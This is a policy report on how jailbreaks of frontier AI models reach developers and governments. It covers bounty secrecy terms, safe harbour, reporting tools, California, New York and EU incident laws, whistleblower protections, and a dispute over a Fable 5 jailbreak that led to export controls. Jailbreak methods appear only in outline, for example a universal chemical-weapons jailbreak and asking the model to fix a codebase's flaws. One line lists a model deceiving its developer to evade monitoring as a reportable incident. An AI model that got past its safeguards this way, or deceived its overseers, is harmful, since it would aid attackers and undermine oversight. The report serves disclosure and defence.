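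Publication is the hardest step to carry over from software security to AI. Publishing a full account of a router flaw does limited damage once most owners have updated their routers, but an account of a biology jailbreak might contain instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, which would remain harmful even after the developer fixed the model. The finder can still publish the fact that a jailbreak existed, its general type and how long the developer took to fix it, while withholding the prompts and answers. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, even a private report can be a problem, because the finder may break the law just by keeping or sending the evidence.

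### What the developers' rules allow

These were the main routes for reporting a jailbreak in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave and the companies' own terms.

| Route | Who can use it | What the finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Nothing: a non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and correspondence |
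| Anthropic's bounty, which covers biology | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone, without payment | The finding, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing; the finder may also tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind | Any user, through feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No agreed terms |
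| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anyone, by email | No agreed terms |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. Google's position is a little more mixed than the table shows. Its reward programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, but kept the non-disclosure agreement.

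Anthropic pays a bounty for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The Fable 5 programme is much more open, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to Anthropic badly needing, after the June shutdown, to show the government a credible way of handling cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports their explanation, since Anthropic announced the programme on the day the controls ended. But Anthropic already told people who found ordinary security flaws that it supported their right to publish, provided they agreed the timing, and that they could report similar flaws to other companies. The Fable 5 programme extends those terms to one kind of jailbreak, and nothing comparable exists for biology.

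Even the open terms leave the timing largely to the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a finder should avoid revealing even the existence of a flaw "to a third party or to the public" until Anthropic gives written notice. Read literally, "third party" includes a government agency. Anthropic is stricter with other companies when it finds a flaw in their software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of 30 days before Anthropic shares details of the most serious flaws publicly with defenders, and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason not to follow those targets.

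Finders who do not qualify for a bounty, or will not sign the required agreement, have few ways to report what they find. In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone to email it about safety problems, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but an emailed report may not reach the right team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He says he received only an automated reply. When he and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they found no way to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgement. These accounts come from two people with an interest in developers paying more attention to outside testers, but the companies' published exclusions support their general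 point.

### How much secrecy developers need

Developers have good reason to want a finding kept secret until it is fixed, because attackers read publications too. Anthropic says it asks finders to coordinate so that early disclosure doesn't harm its services, its customers or anyone else. Its draft severity scale, CJS, reflects the same concern. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers could obtain it, and a public technique gets the highest, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating even though the model has not changed.

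For biology, part of the reason for secrecy remains after a fix, because the answers themselves are hazardous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let non-disclosure agreements cover harmful answers and full prompts indefinitely, but they would allow the finder to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. A developer that forbids somebody to say that a universal jailbreak existed in March and took five weeks to repair seems to be protecting mainly its own reputation.

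Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned of that incentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that developers worry about liability in general, but not that this worry explains any particular unanswered email. An outsider could not tell whether a company feared liability or was too busy to reply.

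A developer that insists on a permanent secrecy agreement may learn of some findings at the same time as attackers do. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X.

### Legal protection and shared channels

Some finders stay quiet because they fear the developer will close their account or sue them, since trying to jailbreak a model often breaks its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. One belonged to an artist investigating whether Midjourney copied existing images. In the United States, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud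 and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks.

The proposed safe harbour has a legal part and a technical part. The developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy, and to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise that person's account. In return, the finder must report flaws promptly, respect other people's data and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection depends on what the finder did, so a criminal can't get it just by claiming to be a researcher.

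The technical half is harder to run, because a developer that sees someone asking for help with a nerve agent cannot tell at that moment whether the person is a researcher. The 2024 proposal suggests that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, or that developers offer an independent appeal after a suspension. A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice has had a policy since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but it isn't clear how far that extends to research on, say, biological misuse.

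Longpre and many of the same researchers returned to the argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed legal safe harbour together with standard report forms and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Safe harbour matters to governments as well as researchers, because someone who fears a lawsuit or losing their account has a reason to report directly to an official without telling the developer.

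FLARE-AI, which some of those researchers released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build the shared system. A finder fills in one form and chooses which developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases should receive it. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refuses the material and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the finder must fill in only six fields. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go into CERT/CC's own case system, where experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

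*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. The tool's designers tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster fixes. They also recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store the reports it sends.

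Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them and pass them on. Until one exists, they ask developers to accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm, publish their grading criteria and exchange more data through the Frontier Model Forum, which has already brokered a data-sharing agreement among its members. They also want every non-disclosure agreement to allow disclosure to other affected developers and to government.

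The clearinghouse also has weaknesses. It would hold the material that FLARE-AI avoids storing. Developers would pay for the rewards it gives to finders, so its founders would have to prevent the companies from using their money to influence its grades. But the proposal includes a limited embargo that no single company can extend indefinitely, which most developers' present rules lack.

### When a finder may go to government first

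A finder's freedom to approach a government depends partly on what they have signed. Someone who joins a biology bounty agrees to keep findings confidential, and neither OpenAI's wording nor Anthropic's, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, makes an exception for officials. Whistleblower law may override such an agreement for some people. A finder who has signed nothing has more freedom but must still decide whether it is wise to go to officials first.

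The case for telling officials at once is strongest when the harm could be severe and could happen soon. A released model stays available throughout an embargo. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already using a flaw as a strong reason to speed up the process. Officials may also be able to help in ways the developer can't, such as warning hospitals or banks to expect a certain kind of attack. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first developer to hear of it can fix only its own.

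A finder also has good reason to take a report beyond the developer when the developer does not answer. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI went unanswered, so he had no response to wait for, and the subject was chemical weapons. Software practice already allows a finder to bring in a coordinator when a vendor does not reply.

A simpler argument against making officials wait is that the embargo exists to keep a flaw from attackers, and a confidential message to a government agency does not make the flaw public.

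Officials can do much more with a report than a software coordinator such as CERT/CC can. A wrong finding takes up some staff time at CERT/CC, but a government that can restrict a model could act on the same finding and cut off millions of people before anyone has repeated the test. Some findings will be wrong. CERT/CC warns that some reports leave out too much for anyone to reproduce the problem, while others describe problems that the vendor already knows about or is fixing. The developer has the fullest access to the model, so it is usually best placed to check a finding quickly. It can also search its records for signs that anyone else has used the technique.

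The developer is also normally the only party that can repair the model, so a finder who tells only the government delays the fix. Agencies do not always pass flaws on to the developer. Anthropic quotes with approval the US government's stated view that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". This implies that the government prefers to keep some flaws secret.

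Most of these objections are to officials acting early or the developer hearing late, but officials can hear early without either happening. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would tell the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo. Officials would know of the danger, and the developer would still have time to answer. Under the commitments Anthropic made in June, officials hear of a finding only after the company has done its own triage. That spares them trivial findings, but they never hear of a serious one that Anthropic wrongly judges insignificant.

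It seems sensible to tell the developer and the government at the same time when a finding could plausibly lead to mass harm, and to tell the developer first, with a deadline, in ordinary cases. Going to the government alone makes sense mainly when the developer has ignored the finder, or when the finder has good reason to think the developer would retaliate or hide the evidence.

The deadline has to give the developer enough time to act. Anthropic gained very little time from being told first, because officials heard in the same week. CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo, had it begun in launch week, would have run until late July, and Anthropic had its improved classifier ready by 30 June. This is only one case, but it suggests that 45 days is ample for this kind of repair. For the worst jailbreaks, the company promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity,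 and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### What the developer should see before officials act

A developer cannot answer a report it has not seen. A summary such as "a tester got the model to find software flaws", without the prompts and full answers, gives the developer almost nothing to check. If it has to guess which report officials are relying on, as Anthropic did in June, it may fix the wrong problem.

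Officials may have reasons to withhold some information from the developer. The finder may be a customer who depends on the developer, or an employee of one, and only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports. Officials may also have learned from secret sources that a foreign group is using the technique. But they can usually share the technical core of the report, the prompts and answers, without revealing who found them or what else they know.

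Telling the developer first is a problem because the developer controls the evidence. If it sees the report before anyone has checked the finding, it can change the model the same day and then truthfully say that nobody can reproduce the result. This can happen even if the developer acts in good faith, because everyone wants a quick repair. The remedy is for an independent tester to repeat the attack and keep the records before the developer changes anything, or for the developer to preserve a copy of the old version. For a serious jailbreak, this has to take hours, not weeks, because people can exploit the flaw until it is fixed.

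American product-safety law offers a model for the developer's right to answer. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, before the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes information that would let the public identify a product's manufacturer, it must normally send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days ahead and give it a reasonable chance to comment. The commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the manufacturer says the information is wrong and the commission decides to publish anyway, the commission must normally give at least five days' further notice, and the manufacturer can ask a court to block publication.

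The commission can shorten the 15-day notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The notice rule does not apply in certain cases, for example once the commission has gone to court over a product it considers an imminent hazard.

The comparison with AI has limits. Section 6(b) governs what the commission tells the public, not whether it may order a product off the market. It guarantees the manufacturer a summary, which would be too little for a developer trying to reproduce a jailbreak, and fifteen days might be too long if attackers were already using the technique. The concern about publicity still partly applies, because a government that restricts a named model also reveals that somebody has found a way past its safeguards. If the same method works on rival models that are still online, attackers know where to try it next.

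The emergency exception is probably the part most worth copying. It lets officials act quickly but requires them to publish their reason for haste, so the manufacturer and the public can examine it. Under a similar rule for AI models, officials could still have acted the day after Amazon's call, but they would have had to publish a finding that waiting for Anthropic's answer would endanger public safety.

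## The channels by which findings reach a government

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain events to officials. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for harm that has already happened, such as deaths or a crippled power grid. A red-team report usually describes harm that somebody could cause, so in most cases nobody has to send it to a government. Findings still reach officials through employees, governments' own testers, and sometimes executives who have personal contact with ministers.

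### What developers have to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires "frontier developers" to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report need only give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

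New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's definitions but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets the deadline in days. It also asks for much more information than California does, including the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and what the developer has done in response.

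| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer concludes, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | The developer learns that its model was involved |
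| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If an incident puts lives at imminent risk | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters almost as much as its length. A California developer that spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies as an incident can argue that it has not yet "discovered" one. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) makes that argument harder, because its 72-hour deadline starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A New York developer that has already warned the police must still file with the state office, according to the law firm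 Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states' offices must review what developers send them. They may pass reports to other authorities, expressly including the federal government under California's law. Neither law sets a deadline for passing reports on, or requires the office to test the model, warn other developers or reply to the developer. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

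### Whether a harmless jailbreak counts

A jailbreak that testers find, and that nobody has used to cause harm, is not a reportable incident in either state, however serious it is. SB 53 and the RAISE Act recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
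- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

Only the entry on deception can apply when nobody has been hurt, but it concerns a model that tricks its developer, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak, in which a person tricks the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover a jailbreak that hurts nobody either, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

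Some jailbreaks might fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even if they led to a disaster. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The part about cyberattacks would seem to exclude a hacker who used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a bank's software and then broke in himself, because a human directed the attack. Officials feared that kind of misuse when they restricted Fable 5.

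The definition also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's defence. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model", a term that covers all the leading chatbots. Anthropic's argument that rival models could find the same software flaws would therefore not help it under this exclusion. Its claim that the flaws were already known might help, if somebody had published them in enough detail.

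The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But the AI Office can also learn of a jailbreak through the code of practice. Developers that sign the code must send the office a report on each of their most powerful models explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, and must update the report when they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. If a developer had relied on its biology classifier to justify a release, a universal jailbreak of that classifier would be hard to leave out of an update. A narrow bypass that yields routine code fixes probably would not require an update. The developer itself decides, at least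 at first, whether one is needed.

American developers can also make a promise to report findings legally enforceable by putting it in their published safety frameworks. California's and New York's laws both let the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but only in a blog post. If it added that promise to its framework, it could face a penalty for breaking it. Both laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that doesn't tell officials about a dangerous jailbreak would still have to avoid misleading the public about such risks.

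There is a reasonable case for leaving out harmless jailbreaks. Testers find them constantly, as the 139 from a two-day NIST exercise suggest, and an office that received every one would struggle to notice the few that mattered. But waiting for harm fits badly with the California Legislature's stated purpose for the reporting duty, which was to let the government respond when new capabilities "may pose a threat to the public". A duty limited to universal jailbreaks, or to those with a large capability gain, would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every jailbreak. New York may be able to add such a duty without a new law, since its new office can make rules on additional reporting, though a developer might dispute the scope of that power.

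### What outsiders can send

Both states must also let members of the public report incidents. The same definition of an incident applies to public and developer reports, so an independent researcher's unused jailbreak does not formally qualify. She can still submit it, but officials "may" review public reports, whereas they must review developers' reports. Neither reporting section entitles her to a reply or gives the developer a right to a copy of her report.

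The EU offers two more specialised routes, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets out what each must contain.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on a model, the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must identify a contact point at the developer, describe the facts, name the relevant provisions and explain why the complainant thinks the developer infringed them. A jailbreak is not in itself an infringement, so the complainant would have to connect it to a legal duty, most likely the duty of developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Amazon might qualify as a downstream provider if it had built a product for the European market on one of Anthropic's models, but reselling access to the model might not be enough. The article does not require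 the AI Office to investigate or to reply by a set date.

Article 90 suits red-team findings better. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can do so even if nobody has been harmed and the developer has broken no rule. The alert must state the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and the developer's contact point in writing. The Commission then decides whether to use its investigative powers, and must inform the board on which the member states sit before doing so.

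The weakness of Article 90 is that only the panel can issue an alert. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak has to persuade the panel to take it up, and has no right to a decision. Anyone may complain about a breach of the Act to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a complaint about one would go to the wrong body.

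### Employees who want to warn officials

SB 53 lets employees report more than it requires companies to report. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most in-house red-teamers. Such an employee may go to the state's Attorney General or "a federal authority" if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Because danger alone is sufficient, she can lawfully report a jailbreak that her employer has no duty to report.

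Suppose a tester finds a reliable way to get expert help with a biological weapon from a model, and her managers decline to fix it. She could report the finding to the Attorney General or to a federal body such as CAISI, and a confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop her. If the company then dismissed her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway.

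This protection has limits:

- It covers reports to the listed recipients, who also include managers and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not cover a post on X, a conversation with a journalist or a warning to a rival developer.
- It covers employees only. A contracted evaluator or a participant in a biology bounty gets nothing from it, and those are the people whose agreements tend to be strictest.
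- A cyber jailbreak qualifies less easily than a biological one, because the same definition of catastrophic risk applies, including the words about human oversight.

Staff in other jobs can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must show each report to their officers and directors, except anyone accused in it. The Attorney General may forward an employee's report to other authorities but has no deadline for acting on it.

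The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on the state's general law.

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model developer. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors and former staff. Whistleblowers are not liable for disclosing confidential information if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach.

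A contracted red-teamer is therefore better protected in Europe than in California, as long as the finding points to a breach. A tester who found a serious danger at a company that had followed every rule would have weaker protection. The directive also works through member states' national laws, so a tester employed in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce.

### Gold Eagle takes software flaws

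The executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* dates the government's announcement of it to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses the clearinghouse and that the Pentagon, Homeland Security and other departments help, as does Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends civilian networks and has no connection with CAISI, the model-testing body.

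Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the clearinghouse to stop organisations from duplicating one another's scans for "software vulnerabilities", find and confirm these flaws, decide which to patch first, and help distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws from across industries. Its announcement was also about flaws in software and networks, and neither document includes jailbreaks.

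The software flaws that Fable 5 found belong at Gold Eagle, which could confirm them and press for a patch. Amazon would have had to report the method of getting Fable 5 to look for flaws separately. Patching the flaws would have made that output less useful to an attacker, but it would not have stopped someone from using the same method on other software.

CISA might be able to accept reports of some jailbreaks under its existing powers. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a federal definition of "security vulnerability" that covers any attribute of software that could help bring about "the defeat of a security control". A classifier looks very much like a security control, and a jailbreak defeats it. However, the power CISA cites for receiving reports covers vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", so a jailbreak of a model that helps run a power company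 would fit more easily than a jailbreak of a consumer chatbot.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse adds to the older reporting system. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), it takes in the large numbers of flaws that AI tools now find, checks them, removes duplicates and discloses them through VINCE, the platform that Carnegie Mellon built and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) uses. CISA tells people with an ordinary vulnerability to keep using VINCE, and a CISA release quoted in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes the clearinghouse as a supplement to existing efforts. However, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* states that after 17 November 2026 anyone who wants CISA to act must use a new platform, VINCE-NT.

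Companies that share findings also want to know whether they could be sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, but Wiley Rein noted that the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. If it lapsed, companies would depend on whatever terms Gold Eagle offers.

There is no clearinghouse for jailbreak reports yet. In late June CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other companies' models. The two agencies would then assess the danger, inform the rest of the government and decide what was safe to tell the public. Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts", but the promise does not name them.

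### When the government's own testers find something

A finding by CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI starts out inside government, but it still has to reach someone who can act on it and the developer, who can fix the problem.

UK AISI had already found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, the technical document describing the model and its tests, records that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic was told. None of the accounts of 12 June mention American officials citing this finding, although it seems at least as serious as Amazon's. The officials may have read the model card and thought the safeguards had since improved, or it may never have reached the people who took Jassy's call.

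Section 3 of the June order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, with results shared with developers "as appropriate". The order focuses on model capability and access before release, and sets no procedure for reporting or handling a jailbreak that government testers find in a model already on sale. If such a finding is classified, the developer may never see enough of it to fix the flaw.

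GAO handled its chatbot tests more openly. It published a report, and the developers responded. That would be too slow in an emergency, but it produced a document that other people could dispute.

### A call to an official

Jassy called about Amazon's finding on a Thursday, and an export order followed on Friday afternoon. No formal channel is nearly that fast. If the finding had been reportable and the deadlines had run from that call, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on Sunday and California's 15-day deadline on 26 June, the day Lutnick began letting customers back onto Mythos 5.

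A call can reach somebody with the authority to decide, and its speed helps if attackers are about to use a technique. A form sent to an emergency-services office in Sacramento might wait days before anyone who understood it passed it on. A caller can also answer questions and raise worries that no form covers, as Jassy did when he told Bessent that his concern extended to every leading model.

Calls are hard to reconstruct later. Accounts still differ on whether Amazon volunteered the finding or an official asked for it, and it is unclear whether the other companies that called had tested the model themselves. A written form on which each caller stated what it had tested, and when, would have settled the second question.

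A short spoken account also leaves much open to interpretation. Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. An official who hears that someone has "jailbroken" a model with Mythos's abilities will probably imagine something worse. Both descriptions could be true of the same test. To judge which is fairer, the official would need to see the prompts and the model's answers, which a telephone call does not convey.

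Officials got a technical check from the NSA, but they had to arrange it in a hurry. The developer's chance to reply was even worse, because it came by telephone and, according to an Anthropic source, with a 90-minute deadline.

The formal channels would not have fixed all of these problems. California and New York will have a written record of each report, but their offices do not have to check it, and the form they use would contain far too little detail for anyone to reproduce a jailbreak. The EU's qualified alert at least requires a reasoned argument from experts who do not work for a competitor. None of these channels guarantees the developer a chance to respond before officials act.

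Access to the informal route is also very uneven. The chief executive of Amazon could raise a bypass with the Treasury Secretary the same day. Barton-Cooper got an automated reply when he wrote to xAI about a chemical weapon, and he would have had no obvious official to call if he had turned to a government. Officials will keep taking calls from people they know, and forbidding this would be foolish. They could, however, ask the caller to send the prompts, answers and model version in writing within hours, and give the technical part to CAISI and the developer at the same time, which in June would have taken part of Thursday evening.

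## Who is credible as the source of a finding

Amazon's finding reached the government through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A source told the outlet that companies trust him as "a sober actor", which may be why executives take their worries to him. But Bessent could not rerun a jailbreak himself, so until somebody qualified had checked the finding, he had to decide how far to believe the people describing it. Most officials who receive such reports will be in the same position. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* adds that it was unclear how much cybersecurity talent the administration had left after several departures from the White House.

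### What to ask about a source

An official who cannot repeat a test can still ask about the person reporting it:

- Expertise: can the source tell a working attack from one that only looks convincing? A security engineer's opinion is worth a lot on a software flaw and very little on a nerve agent.
- Access: did the source run the test, watch it, read about it or hear about it from someone else?
- Independence: who gains or loses if officials believe the finding?
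- Track record: how did the source's earlier claims hold up?
- Openness of method: has the source handed over the prompts, the answers and the model version, at least in private?
- Willingness to be checked: will the source let a sceptic repeat the test?

Public disputes about credibility are mostly about the source's independence, which is a poor guide to whether a finding is true. For example, a rival bookshop might report that a bookseller's chatbot gives away the endings of novels. The rival wants the bookseller's customers, but its report may still be true. A source's openness and willingness to be checked are better guides, because an official can test them the same day by asking the source for its logs.

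Each kind of author tends to be strong on some of these points and weak on others.

| Author | Usually strong on | Usually weak on | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access, expertise | Independence | Understates flaws in its own product |
| Government testers | Expertise, no product to sell | Openness, since some of their work is secret | Overstate dangers their agency would take the blame for missing |
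| Contracted evaluators | Expertise, early access | Independence | Soften findings so that the developer invites them back |
| Customers and partners | Knowledge of the product in use | Independence | Report what suits their own business |
| Independent researchers | No commercial tie to the developer | Access | Overstate a discovery for attention or prize money |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers are biased because they like to boast of models that withstood outside red-teaming, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. That gives a contracted evaluator some reason to press only some of its disagreements, although Gleave's complaint shows that a contractor can criticise its clients in public.

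Government testers can also have a stake in the result. The NSA had the expertise to judge Amazon's finding but, if the Washington Post's account is right, it already favoured the export controls that its review would help justify.

### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon had conflicting interests in Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend $100 billion on cloud services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Gizmodo's *Why would Amazon's CEO try to kneecap Anthropic by tattling to Trump* asks why a company in that position would raise the alarm while Anthropic was preparing to go public. An investor who reports a defect in its own investment risks losing money, which makes a knowingly false alarm less likely.

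Amazon also builds its own models, so it might gain customers that Anthropic lost. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service too, and could expect some of the blame if a customer used one for an attack. Any of these interests might explain why Jassy raised the finding with Bessent, but they could not have made Fable 5 produce an answer that its safeguards would otherwise have blocked.

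Motive could still have affected what Amazon chose to test. According to Moussouris, the researchers tried their request on three models, all Anthropic's. Those results would show an official that Fable 5 could be coaxed into helping, but not whether GPT-5.5 or Amazon's own models would do the same. Amazon may have had an innocent reason for the choice, such as checking a new product before its customers relied on it. But Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reports that it remains unclear why the company tested Fable 5's safeguards at all.

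Amazon was a strong source on expertise and access, and telling Anthropic first counts in its favour. It was much weaker on openness, and would not even confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Outsiders therefore had to judge the finding from the accounts of people who had read the report or heard about it.

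Anthropic had the most obvious interest, since it was judging a flaw in a product it wanted back on sale. Its first statement also left out the code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, so officials had reason to look for other omissions. But Anthropic named the less capable models that it said matched Fable 5's results, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, so anyone with Amazon's report and ordinary access to those models could test the claim. A specific claim that others can test deserves more weight than a company's general assurance that its product is safe.

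Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 offers attackers no such unique abilities. Both claims help sell the products. Because the two products share one underlying model, both claims can be true only if the safeguards work. Anthropic's own statements can't establish that, because the safeguards are what is in dispute.

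### The expert Anthropic chose

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Her credentials are strong. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she created Microsoft's first bug bounty and the Pentagon's, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

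Willison (2026) quotes an article from The Atlantic in which Moussouris says that Anthropic is not paying her. That gives her one less reason to please the company, but she had a settled view of the policy before she saw the report. She spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, to win exemptions for defensive security work. Anthropic could have guessed how she would feel about an export order on a tool that defenders use.

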